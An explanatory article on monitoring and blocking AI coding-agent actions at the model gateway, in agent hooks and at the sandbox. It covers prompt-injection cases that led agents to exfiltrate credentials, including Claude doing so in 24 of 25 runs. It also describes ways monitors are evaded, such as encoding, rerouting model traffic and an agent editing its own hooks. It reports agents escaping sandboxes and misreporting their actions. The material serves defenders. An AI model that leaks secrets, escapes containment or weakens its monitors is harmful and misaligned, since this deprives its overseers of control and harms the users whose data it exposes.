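# Observing one AI agent action at the model gateway, in agent hooks and at the sandbox boundary

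## An agent's action and the three places it can be observed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the system reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's machine until it has a result to report. The model's output depends on the text it has just been given, so the source code alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will do next. The people who run agents therefore want to record its actions and block some of them before they happen. They can do either at several points between the model and the computer, but records of the same action from two of these points may have very little in common.

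### The agent loop

The model acts on the computer only through other code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses the same word for the core of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, and describes it in enough detail to follow one step through the whole loop.

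The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and finally the user's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model provider over HTTP. The model's reply contains either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields for Claude models as an identifier, a name and an input. In Bolin's example, the tool is "shell", the argument is the command `cat README.md`, which prints that file, and the call has its own identifier.

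Up to this point the tool call is only text. The harness may refuse it or ask the user first. If the harness goes ahead, it passes the call to the code that executes it, a step called dispatch. The shell tool starts a process, which prints the file. The harness then appends the output to the conversation under the same identifier and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

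Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, which Bolin explains keeps every request self-contained. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anyone recording the traffic between harness and model therefore captures the results of earlier calls as well as the newest proposal.

Some tools skip dispatch. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the user's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure and return their results inside the model's reply.

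Other tools run as separate programs, usually reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that talks to the model is the host. It creates one client for each server, and the server, which may be a local process or a remote service, offers the tools. The model gets MCP tools in the same list as the built-in ones. Bolin's sample list, for example, has a weather forecast tool from an MCP server alongside the shell. To dispatch a call to an MCP tool, the harness sends a message to the server instead of starting a command itself.

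### An action that goes wrong: "make test"

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to test a repository (a project's folder of source code). The model proposes a shell call with the command `make test`. Make is a build program that looks up the entry "test" in a file inside the repository and runs the commands it finds there. Here, those commands start a build script that an attacker has altered. The script runs the tests, but it also reads a credentials file on the developer's machine and opens a connection to an outside host.

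An action is one tool call and all its effects on files, processes and networks. The proposal, the processes Make starts, the read of the credentials file and the outgoing connection are therefore all part of one action, even though the developer asked for only part of it and the model proposed only running the tests.

This attack resembles indirect prompt injection and is easily confused with it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes prompt injection as hidden instructions in what looks like ordinary input. The injection is direct when the instructions come through the user, and indirect when they reach the model through something the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a staged indirect injection in which an agent was told to clone and build a C project whose README file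 pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. Using a command disguised as a necessary build step, the prompt led the agent to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to a collection server.

In that experiment, the model was deceived, and the harmful command was part of what the agent set out to run. With `make test`, the model need not have read anything hostile, and it proposes the command a careful engineer would have typed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats these as separate risks of any outside resource, whose code may do harm when it runs and whose text may mislead the model. Auditing the code does not protect against misleading text, and even a perfect detector of injected instructions would find nothing wrong with a model that proposes `make test`.

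### Gateway, hook and sandbox

Any place where someone can record an action is an observation point. Three of them lie at different stages of the loop.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes the model gateway as a proxy that an organisation runs between the agent and a model provider. The harness sends its requests to the gateway, which checks the developer's credential, replaces it with the organisation's own and forwards the request. Anthropic lists uses such as attributing usage to developers or teams, enforcing budgets and logging every model request. Prompts, replies and proposed tool calls all pass through the gateway, but what a command does on the machine appears there only as text that the harness later sends back to the model.

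"Gateway" can also mean a tool gateway, a proxy between the harness and remote tool servers. Cassolato (2025), in *Advanced authentication and authorization for MCP Gateway*, describes one that places several MCP servers behind a single endpoint. Some products serve as both model and tool gateways. The *Introduction* to agentgateway describes an open-source proxy, hosted by the Linux Foundation, that can handle traffic to models, to MCP servers and between agents. A company's claim to log everything "at the gateway" is therefore ambiguous unless the company specifies which traffic it means.

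The two positions differ in how much context they offer. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. A proxy in front of those servers therefore handles only the call, the answer and whatever context the host sends, and often lacks the original request. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes each call easier to control but adds no context. The tool's name now travels in an HTTP header, so a gateway can authorise a call without parsing its body, but the protocol no longer has a session identifier and each request stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the `make test` case, a tool gateway has nothing to record because the harness runs the command through its local shell tool.

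Agent hooks observe an action at dispatch. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the PreToolUse and PostToolUse events fire on almost every tool call. The harness passes the hook a structured description of the event, including the tool's name and input. For `make test`, the PreToolUse hook receives the command and some surrounding detail. It runs inside the agent loop, immediately before the command starts as a process.

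The sandbox boundary limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach, and it is enforced outside the agent's code. Anthropic sandboxes Claude Code with operating system facilities (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). By default, the sandbox allows reading, allows writing inside the project's workspace and denies network access. Under those defaults, the altered script could read the credentials file unless another rule protected it, but it could not connect to the outside host.

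Developers choose where to draw this boundary. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel. Anthropic first put the entire harness inside it, but then any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable, so the company moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The boundary may also cover only some tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

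### Recording and blocking

A place that offers a good record does not necessarily offer a good way to intervene, and the reverse is also true.

Hooks can both record an action and block it. Anthropic gives the example of a PreToolUse hook that looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. When the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the harness passes the command to the hook's script, the script returns "deny", and the harness drops the call and shows the model the reason. If the script exits without returning a decision, as it does when a hook only writes to a log, the call is not approved automatically but continues through the normal permission process. A hook that runs after the tool has finished cannot prevent effects that have already occurred.

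The model gateway can block an action only by withholding the request or the reply. Once the harness receives the tool call, it can send it to the shell without going through the gateway.

Claude Cowork's sandbox can block an agent's actions but provides little record of them to companies that want one. Companies that evaluated the product asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on an employee's computer for signs of attack, could not look inside. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked this software, so the whole virtual machine appeared to the software as one opaque process. For now, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is no substitute for live monitoring.

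Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before they enter the model's context, because once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call to some service. An investigator who reads the log later may find nothing unusual.

### Why one layer is not enough

Defence in depth means stacking several protections so that an attack which gets past one can still be stopped by another. It is useful because single protections often miss things. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many people had stopped reading them. Its automatic mode, which replaces many of those prompts, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it executes. In a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, but around 5–6% of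 the time when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. These figures come from the vendor and measure different things, so they can't be combined into an overall rate.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that, among routine setup steps, asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch it. Anthropic concludes that only a control in the environment could have stopped Claude, either a file boundary around the credentials or a block on the outgoing connection.

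Help Net Security reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, who call default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. A policy engine evaluates each call and refuses whatever the policy does not expressly allow. The article adds that this check works when the others fail, even if the model is misbehaving or the prompt is poisoned. That seems right when an agent has been manipulated into issuing an unusual command. It is much less convincing for `make test`, where the model is behaving well, the prompt is clean, and almost any policy for a coding agent would have to permit the command, because the policy engine evaluates the call and cannot evaluate the script that the call starts.

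### The semantic gap

The problem with `make test` is an example of what Zheng and colleagues call the semantic gap, the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions on the system. In their example, an agent that is supposed to tidy up code reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor instead. A monitor inside the application may record a successful "execute script" call, while one in the operating system records a shell process writing to a file. Both entries are accurate, but neither would give a reader any particular reason for alarm.

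The gap exists because an instruction such as "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" gives the purpose of the work but does not specify which files the agent will read or which programs it will start. The operating system handles those files and programs but has no information about their purpose. Zheng and colleagues call a stream of system events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise". That overstates it, since a process that reads credentials and then contacts an unknown host deserves a second look whatever the instructions were. But some test suites need credentials and contact outside services, and the system events alone will not show whether this is such a case.

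Observing from the model's side also has a weakness, because the purpose visible there is only text. The user's request and the model's stated plan stay the same whether or not the effects match them. AgentSight tries to join that text to system events. Without this link, an observer near the model sees a developer who wants tests and an agent that ran them, while an observer in the operating system sees a process, several levels below a shell, that opened a credentials file and then a network connection.

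## What the model gateway observes

The model gateway is the closest of the three observation points to the model and the furthest from the computer, so its log provides good evidence of what an agent was asked to do but weak evidence of what it did.

### One request, from credential to tool result

The gateway logs requests under the name associated with the harness's credential, which may be that of a developer, a team or an automated service. Agents that share a key appear under the same name, so the harness has to supply a session identifier to distinguish them.

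The request body contains the model's name, the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the message history. Because a harness such as Codex resends the whole history with every request, the log grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). After 100 rounds the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the requests together have carried 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. An operator can save space by storing only each request's new messages. Some services let the harness refer to an earlier reply by its identifier instead of resending it, and then the gateway has to rebuild the history from its own log.

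The reply usually arrives as a stream of events. In Anthropic's API, a tool call starts with an event that contains the call's identifier and the tool's name. The arguments follow as fragments of JSON, a text format for structured data, and another event marks the end of the call. The gateway must join the fragments before it has a command to evaluate. The stream ends with the token counts and the reason the model stopped, in this case to call a tool.

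After that, the gateway receives nothing about the action until the harness makes its next request. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, an article for the monitoring company Datadog, includes the code of a small agent loop that makes the order clear. The program adds a tool's output to the history only after the tool has finished, so the result can't reach a gateway any earlier. If the developer closes the session first, it never gets there. (Server tools, which the provider runs, are an exception.)

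The result is also only what the harness reports. In Matsuzaki's code, a security check can replace a tool's output with a notice that the content was blocked, but the program labels the result "success" either way. A gateway that logged only the label would record a normal call. This is probably a shortcut in a demonstration, but a gateway cannot check such a label against what happened on the machine.

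### The gateway's record of "make test"

For the `make test` action, a thorough gateway log might contain the following entries. The values are invented.

| Message | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Time, user, session | 10:02:11, developer 17, session 4f |
| | Tools offered | shell, read file, edit file |
| | Newest message | "Test this repository" |
| First reply | Time completed | 10:02:13 |
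| | Text | "I'll run the test suite." |
| | Tool call | identifier `call_01`, tool `shell`, command `make test` |
| | Stop reason and usage | tool call; 6,140 tokens in, 48 out |
| Second request | Time | 10:02:39 |
| | Tool result | identifier `call_01`, "24 tests passed" |
| Second reply | Text | "All 24 tests pass." |

The log is accurate, but it contains no trace of the credentials file or the outgoing connection. The tool result is whatever the commands printed, and an attacker who controls the build script controls much of that output. The model's second reply repeats the output, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The timestamps don't help much either, because the 26 seconds between the first reply and the second request include any wait for the user's approval, the build, the tests and the theft.

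If the agent had opened the build script before running it, the script's text would be in the logged history, where a person or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe) could find the altered lines. But an agent does not need to read a build script to run the tests.

### What the gateway can decide before execution

The gateway first decides whether to forward the request. If it blocks the request, the model never receives the prompt and proposes nothing. Requests also carry tool results, so the same check can keep a poisoned web page or document from reaching the model, but only after the tool that fetched it has run.

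After the model replies, the gateway can remove a tool call from the reply so that the harness doesn't dispatch it. The harness must still be able to parse the reply, so the gateway can, for example, replace the call with a short refusal and change the stop reason to match. The gateway can also hold the call until a person or a slower check approves or rejects it, provided the harness doesn't time out first.

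The most drastic option is to stop the session by refusing all its further requests. An agent that relies on the model to choose each step then can't start another step. But any command it has already started keeps running, and the whole theft in the `make test` example happens within one command.

Matsuzaki demonstrated such checks on an agent that was asked to summarise an issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The issue contained a hidden instruction to call a second tool, which returned a dummy credential, and to include that credential in the answer. Datadog's AI Guard evaluated the conversation before the first model call, before each tool call, after each tool result and before the final answer. It passed the user's request and the call that fetched the issue, then flagged the issue's text as an injection, the request for the credential as attempted data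 theft, and both the returned credential and the final answer as unsafe. Matsuzaki had switched blocking off so that the attack would run to the end.

AI Guard runs inside the application, so this was not a test of a gateway. But the material it evaluated also passes through one.

The history made a difference. When Matsuzaki ran the same attack on a managed Amazon agent, the developer's check received only the current call's name, path and arguments. It recognised the dummy credential in the tool's output but could not judge the decision to ask for it. A call for a local secret looks wrong mainly because the user wanted a summary of a bug report, and a model gateway normally receives both the user's request and the call. This evidence comes from one attack staged by a vendor, with no ordinary traffic to show how often the product raises false alarms. The attack also included a suspicious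 call for the product to detect, and `make test` is not suspicious.

### Streaming, buffering and late detection

Streaming lets the user start reading before the model has finished writing, but the gateway can't take back text it has already forwarded.

If the gateway buffers the reply, it collects all of it and runs its checks before passing anything on. The harness can't act on an unapproved call, but the user sees nothing until the checks finish. If the gateway forwards each event as it arrives and runs the checks in parallel, the user notices no delay, but the harness may dispatch the call before the checks finish. A command can start within milliseconds of the last fragment. Matsuzaki measured about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds for each AI Guard evaluation, which would be far too slow to finish before the command starts.

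A gateway can forward ordinary text immediately and start buffering when an event marks the start of a tool call. The harness can't run the call until it has the complete arguments, so buffering adds little more delay than the check takes. The user may see a sentence or two of explanation before the gateway checks the call, which is harmless unless that text contains something the operator wants to block.

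The six checks in Matsuzaki's demonstration added over 10 seconds to a single user request. At the same average speed, an agent that needed 100 rounds, with one check on each request and one on each reply, would spend nearly six minutes waiting. An operator could reserve the slow checks for risky tools, but a coding agent constantly uses its riskiest tool, the shell.

Late detection can take more time and cover more of the session because it doesn't hold up the agent. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, which reviews an agent's whole trajectory, meaning its sequence of steps. Snowflake plans to offer the system in its own AI gateway. A small model screens each trajectory, and a larger reasoning model then examines the suspicious ones with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. Administrators can investigate using the output, which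 includes a decision, the evidence for it and a confidence score.

In Snowflake's own trials, the system's alerts depended heavily on context. Over three weeks, it reviewed about 6,000 sessions from staff employed to test systems by attacking them. It initially found potentially risky activity for every one of these staff members, but issued no alerts once it considered what they were authorised to do. In a separate set of about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. Two were doing legitimate development work that resembled a network scan. The third case was a real problem, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. An alert about such an action comes after the damage is done, though it is useful to whoever has to repair it.

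Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day. That seems a manageable number to investigate, but it doesn't show how many dangerous trajectories the system passes as benign. Snowflake had three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the system had cleared, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. However, if all three models missed the same problem, no human would have reviewed it.

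### What the gateway misses

Attackers can target the classifier as well as the agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of assessments by the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them. The team found that social engineering, gradual manipulation and misdirection through legitimate workflows routinely defeat prompt-based guardrails and models used as judges. One of its examples of misdirection, installing a malicious package, resembles the `make test` case.

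Encoding makes injected instructions even harder for the classifier to detect. Matsuzaki warns that an attacker can encode an instruction, split it across several documents or write it so that it takes effect only after several turns. The full history makes split or delayed instructions easier to detect, as long as the classifier reads enough of it. Encoding can also hide a command that the model sends to the shell. A gateway can decode a common format such as Base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters and digits, but if the decoded command downloads and runs a program, the program's text never passes through the gateway. When Codex uses OpenAI's service to condense a long conversation, the result includes an encrypted item that, by design, a gateway can store but can't read.

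A gateway also misses any model traffic that takes another route. In many setups, the harness reaches the gateway through a configurable address. A developer with a personal key can change that address, and a script started by the agent can call another model directly. The resulting gap in the gateway's log looks the same as a period of inactivity. A straightforward remedy is to let the agent's machine reach models only through the gateway, though actions can still bypass the gateway in other ways.

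### NVIDIA Sentry

NVIDIA built that remedy into hardware with Sentry, a monitoring and enforcement system announced on 28 September 2026. Sentry runs on a separate processor on the only path from a node (one server in a larger installation) to the model. According to *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), the company built Sentry because several AI laboratories had reported agents breaking out of the environments meant to contain them, and some of those agents had misreported what they did. A monitor that relies on accurate data from the agent's machine would be of limited use in such a case.

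The separate processor is a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), which handles a server's network traffic and runs its own software. The agents run on the server's main processors inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox software. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the gateway component, DOCA Tower, as a transparent proxy based on Envoy, an open-source proxy. Traffic passes through a transparent proxy whether or not the harness has the proxy's address in its settings, so changing an address there doesn't bypass it.

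Model traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy that only forwarded it would reveal little beyond its destination and size. According to the summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, which the company labels as AI-generated, Tower terminates the encrypted connection, reads the request and checks it against rules written for Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. The summary also mentions specialised models that classify the agent's communications, either while the traffic waits or separately from it. Like any other gateway, Sentry therefore has to choose between delaying traffic and detecting problems late.

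Beyond the model gateway, Sentry also governs access to tools and data, and a component called DOCA Argus inspects the memory of the agent's environment from outside. That inspection could in principle connect a request to the program that sent it, which an ordinary gateway can't do. For `make test`, the gateway part would still log a harmless command. Sentry has a better chance of stopping the theft at the outgoing connection, if that connection passes through the DPU and the policy doesn't allow the destination.

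The separate hardware makes Sentry harder to switch off. An agent that escapes its sandbox and takes over the host's operating system could disable a gateway running on the same machine, but the DPU is in a different security domain. The separate hardware doesn't make Sentry better at recognising harm. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* similarly says that reliable detection remains an open question and depends on how operators configure the policies and how well the system identifies bad behaviour.

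"Only path" describes one design, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD, and is true only of traffic wired to pass through a DPU. WWT, a systems integrator, explains that agent traffic over Ethernet between racks crosses a BlueField-4 DPU, while traffic between graphics processors inside a rack uses a different link and doesn't cross a DPU. The location of the harness also matters. NVIDIA says in its press release that Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents run the agent loop on a separate server from the sandboxes where the work happens. A DPU attached only to the sandbox server would then presumably handle the agent's tool traffic but none of its prompts. Most coding agents don't run on this equipment at all. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers for now, so it can't help a developer who runs `make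 test` on a laptop.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) attribute the figure to the company, and HotHardware said at the launch that there were few details about what it meant. As of late October 2026, no independent test of the figure appears to have been published.

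The claim also doesn't specify when the timing begins. Milliseconds are plausible for cutting off traffic once a rule has matched, such as a ban on an unlisted address. They are less plausible if they include the time a language model takes to judge whether an agent has strayed from its task, since AI Guard needed well over a second per check, though a small specialised classifier could be much faster. Even milliseconds may be too long to stop the theft of a credential, because a credentials file can fit in a single network packet and Sentry would have to decide before that packet left the DPU.

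## What agent hooks observe

Unlike the gateway, a hook can look around the machine, because it is ordinary code running on the same computer as the agent.

### The sequence of events

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run a hook, but only a handful matter for a single shell command. SessionStart fires when the session opens, and UserPromptSubmit fires when the developer sends a request, before the model receives it. PreToolUse fires when the model proposes a call. If the call needs permission, PermissionRequest fires just before the harness asks the user. PostToolUse fires after the command finishes, or PostToolUseFailure fires instead if the call failed. Stop fires when the model finishes responding.

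A hook can be a shell command, a request to a web service, a call to an MCP tool or a question to a model. An experimental type starts a second agent that can read files before it decides. A setting called a matcher limits a hook to certain tools, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. For example, on Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code runs commands through a PowerShell tool, so a hook that matches only "Bash" never fires.

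Before a tool call, the harness gives the hook the tool's name and input, the session and call identifiers, the current folder and the permission mode. For a shell command, the input contains the command text and sometimes the model's short description of its purpose. The hook also receives the path of the conversation transcript, so it can look up what the user asked for. The harness writes that file with some delay, so the newest messages may be missing.

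After the call, the hook also receives the tool's response. In recent versions, this can include a list of files that a shell command changed in a Git repository (a folder whose history the Git program tracks). Anthropic describes the list as best effort and advises using it to find what to review, not to enforce a policy. The list omits files that Git ignores and files that a command only reads.

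### The hook's record of "make test"

A script that logs both events for the same `make test` action might write the following. The values are again invented, and the script adds the times itself.

| Event | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| PreToolUse | Time | 10:02:13 |
| | Session, folder, permission mode | 4f, `/home/dev17/shop`, default |
| | Tool and call identifier | Bash, `call_01` |
| | Command | `make test` |
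| | Description | "Run test suite" |
| PostToolUse | Time | 10:02:39 |
| | Tool and call identifier | Bash, `call_01` |
| | Tool response | "24 tests passed" |
| | Changed files | none listed |

The first entry doesn't prove that the command ran, because the user or another hook could still have blocked it. The second shows that the harness ran the command and got a result, which someone reading only the gateway log would have to infer from the next request. Neither entry records the build script, the credentials file or the outgoing connection.

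To look for the cause, a more thorough hook could open the makefile before allowing `make test`, find the build script it calls, and compare that script with a reviewed version. This would catch the altered script in the example, but it would be much harder in general because a build file can assemble its commands as it runs, a script can download more code, and either file can change between the check and the run.

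### Allowing, denying and rewriting

A PreToolUse hook can return one of four decisions. "Allow" normally skips the permission prompt, "deny" prevents the call, and "ask" prompts the user to approve it. "Defer" ends the turn so that another program can collect an answer and resume the call later, and it works only in non-interactive runs. If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". An "allow" can't override a deny rule in the harness's own permission settings.

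The hook can also replace the tool's input. For example, an operator could replace `make test` with a command that runs the tests in a container without credentials. The harness then checks the new command against its permission rules. After the call, a PostToolUse hook can replace the tool's result before the model receives it, for instance to remove a password.

When a hook rewrites a command and edits its result, the gateway's log holds the model's original command but the edited result. Matching hooks run in parallel, so a separate logging hook would presumably also record the original command, even though the harness ran the rewritten one.

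After a hook denies a command, the model may try another way to do the same thing. A hook that looks for `rm -rf` will not recognise a short Python program that deletes the same folder. Anthropic recommends using the permission system rather than a hook's command filter for a hard allow or deny, because the filter can't always determine which commands a line of shell code will run.

### When a hook crashes or times out

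By default, most Claude Code hooks fail open. A command hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2 or by printing a denial. If it exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, and prints no decision, the call goes ahead. The call also goes ahead if the hook's script is missing or a web service returns an error. These hooks time out after ten minutes by default, so a stalled check can delay the agent that long and then let the call through. In all these cases the normal permission process still applies, and the user may be asked to approve the call.

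Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set a command or web hook to block the call when the hook fails, which includes crashes, timeouts and unreadable output. But one mistyped path can then stop every command the hook covers. By contrast, in Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents, a PreToolUse hook that times out blocks the call by default.

A working hook can also fail to block an action because its decision arrives too late. If the script hands its decision to a background process and exits, the harness soon stops reading the output, and a later denial has no effect.

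### Elastic's record of 13 million events

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a company-wide deployment of hooks. Elastic, which makes the Elasticsearch search and logging software, had given hundreds of developers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Elastic's security team wrote a 280-line script for Cursor's hooks that records each event as one line in a local file. Software already on each machine then sends the lines to a central database. In the two months after a rollout in May, the company collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

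There are fewer than 13 million actions because a single shell command in Cursor can produce three events. Cursor fires one before the command, one after it and another for any tool call that succeeds.

Elastic decided to record actions without blocking any. Cursor still pauses at some events to wait for an answer, so Elastic's hook script answers "allow" before it writes to the log. If the disk is full or the logging code has a bug, the developer isn't held up, but a command may run without being recorded.

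Two deployment problems had the same effect on a larger scale. Cursor splits the path of a hook's script at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran and produced no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, so no events arrived until people restarted the editor, even though the deployment software had reported success on every machine.

The log showed that agents normally read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They also used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. The company's previous list included only the servers people had remembered to mention. Agents routinely read `.env` files, which often hold passwords as well as ordinary connection settings, so one such read is weak evidence of an attack. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own history. On a machine that normally has about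 four `.env` reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project folder would be worth investigating.

The search finds only reads that the agent makes with its own tools. It would miss the read in the `make test` example, where the altered build script opens the credentials file itself. Elastic also chose to leave prompts, model replies and file contents out of the log, which made the rollout easier to explain to staff. An investigator can therefore see the command but not the request that led to it. The totals count only events that arrived, so they don't show what share of actions the hooks missed.

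### Aegis: checking calls in a separate service

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a system designed to block tool calls, which Elastic's script never does. Aegis modifies the libraries that an agent uses to call a model. When a reply contains a tool call, the modified library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service. That service returns "allow", "block" or "pending", and a pending call waits up to five minutes for a human reviewer. The paper calls this service a gateway, but the service receives proposed calls from inside the agent and doesn't carry the model's traffic.

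The service first extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, so that an attacker can't hide a command deep inside them. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, shell tricks and the names of sensitive files. Finally, it applies the operator's policies, such as a rule about which arguments a tool may receive.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Aegis is therefore fast enough to run before every command, whereas Datadog's AI Guard needed more than a second per check. Aegis is fast because it matches text against fixed patterns, but this is also its main weakness.

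Aegis's score of 48 out of 48 is compatible with a true miss rate of one attack in twenty, even if the attacks were a random sample of everything an agent might face. If Aegis missed a fraction *p* of all attacks, its chance of catching 48 in a row would be (1 − *p*)^48, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 6%. The suite contained only two cases of data theft, so the same calculation for that category allows a miss rate of up to 78%.

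The attacks weren't a random sample either, because Yuan and colleagues derived them from documented techniques, and most belong to the same categories as the patterns. I think the suite is a good test of whether the software recognises what it was designed to recognise. It doesn't measure how well the software performs against someone who has read the public patterns and rewrites an attack until none of them matches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

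The false positive rate also depends on the sample. All six errors were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, and the harmless calls were mostly database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing. A coding agent might trigger more false alarms, because the shell patterns look for special characters and for downloads with `curl` or `wget`, which are common in its ordinary commands. Even at 1.2%, an agent that made 300 calls would stop unnecessarily three or four times. By contrast, the command `make test` matches none of the patterns.

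### Approval by people and by a classifier

When a hook returns "ask", the decision passes to a person. Claude Code originally relied on people for most of its protection. It let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, and even a careful reader would approve most of it, so the approval rate of about 93% doesn't by itself prove inattention. But a person who has just approved a long run of harmless commands is less likely to notice a harmful one. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Interruption works when an agent is slowly drifting off its task, but it would come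 too late to stop a theft that takes a fraction of a second.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of prompts with its sandbox and with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which an agent does more than the user wanted. This figure doesn't measure how well it detects outside attacks. It also doesn't cover running `make test` for a developer who asked for tests, because that action isn't overeager.

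Hooks and auto mode can interfere with each other. An "ask" from a hook normally still goes to the user, so an operator can require a person's approval for a few dangerous commands. But if a hook rewrites a command, the classifier has reviewed only the model's original version. Claude Code may then deny the rewritten call until the model proposes it again for review.

### Hooks that the agent or the repository can change

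A hook and the agent usually both run under the developer's account. In Anthropic's example, the script that blocks `rm -rf` is stored inside the project folder, where the agent does most of its editing. Claude Code normally picks up changes to hook settings while a session is running, and Anthropic tells users that they can ask Claude to change a hook. Unless another rule protects these files, an agent that can edit the project can therefore weaken the check on its next command. A build script that the agent starts could do the same.

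Organisations can put hooks in centrally managed settings, which user or project settings can't disable. They can also forbid all other hooks, with a few exceptions. This protects the configuration, but the script it points to also needs protection. On machines without central management, Elastic used a hook command that contains a compressed copy of the script. Each time the command runs, it checks the installed script against a known fingerprint and replaces the script if they don't match.

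Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and that the owner of a local log file can alter it before the machine sends it. An agent running under that owner's account could presumably alter it too. In response, Elastic looks for machines that are active but have stopped sending events.

Aegis protects its log better. It signs each record and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes changes to old entries detectable. But the code that intercepts calls still runs inside the agent's process. Yuan and colleagues' threat model excludes calls that bypass the modified library, and Aegis would have no record of them.

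A repository can also define its own hooks, and in Claude Code this gave attackers a way to target developers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer would download a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file would define a hook. Claude Code read that file during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran the attacker's hook. The attack didn't require deceiving a model, and the hook could run before the model had proposed any tool call, so neither a gateway's check on replies nor a PreToolUse hook would have had anything to examine.

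Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Non-interactive runs are still an exception for some hooks. A project can define a skill, a packaged set of instructions for the agent, and attach hooks to it. When a non-interactive run uses that skill, Claude Code registers the skill's hooks even if nobody has trusted the folder. An automated job that runs Claude Code on a stranger's proposed change could therefore execute a hook that the stranger wrote.

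## What the sandbox boundary observes

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to a process while it runs, so the limits hold even if a harmless-looking command does something unexpected. The sandbox is therefore the first of the three observation points that could record the theft in the `make test` example. How much it records depends on its design, and some sandboxes block an access without logging it.

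### Rules enforced by the operating system

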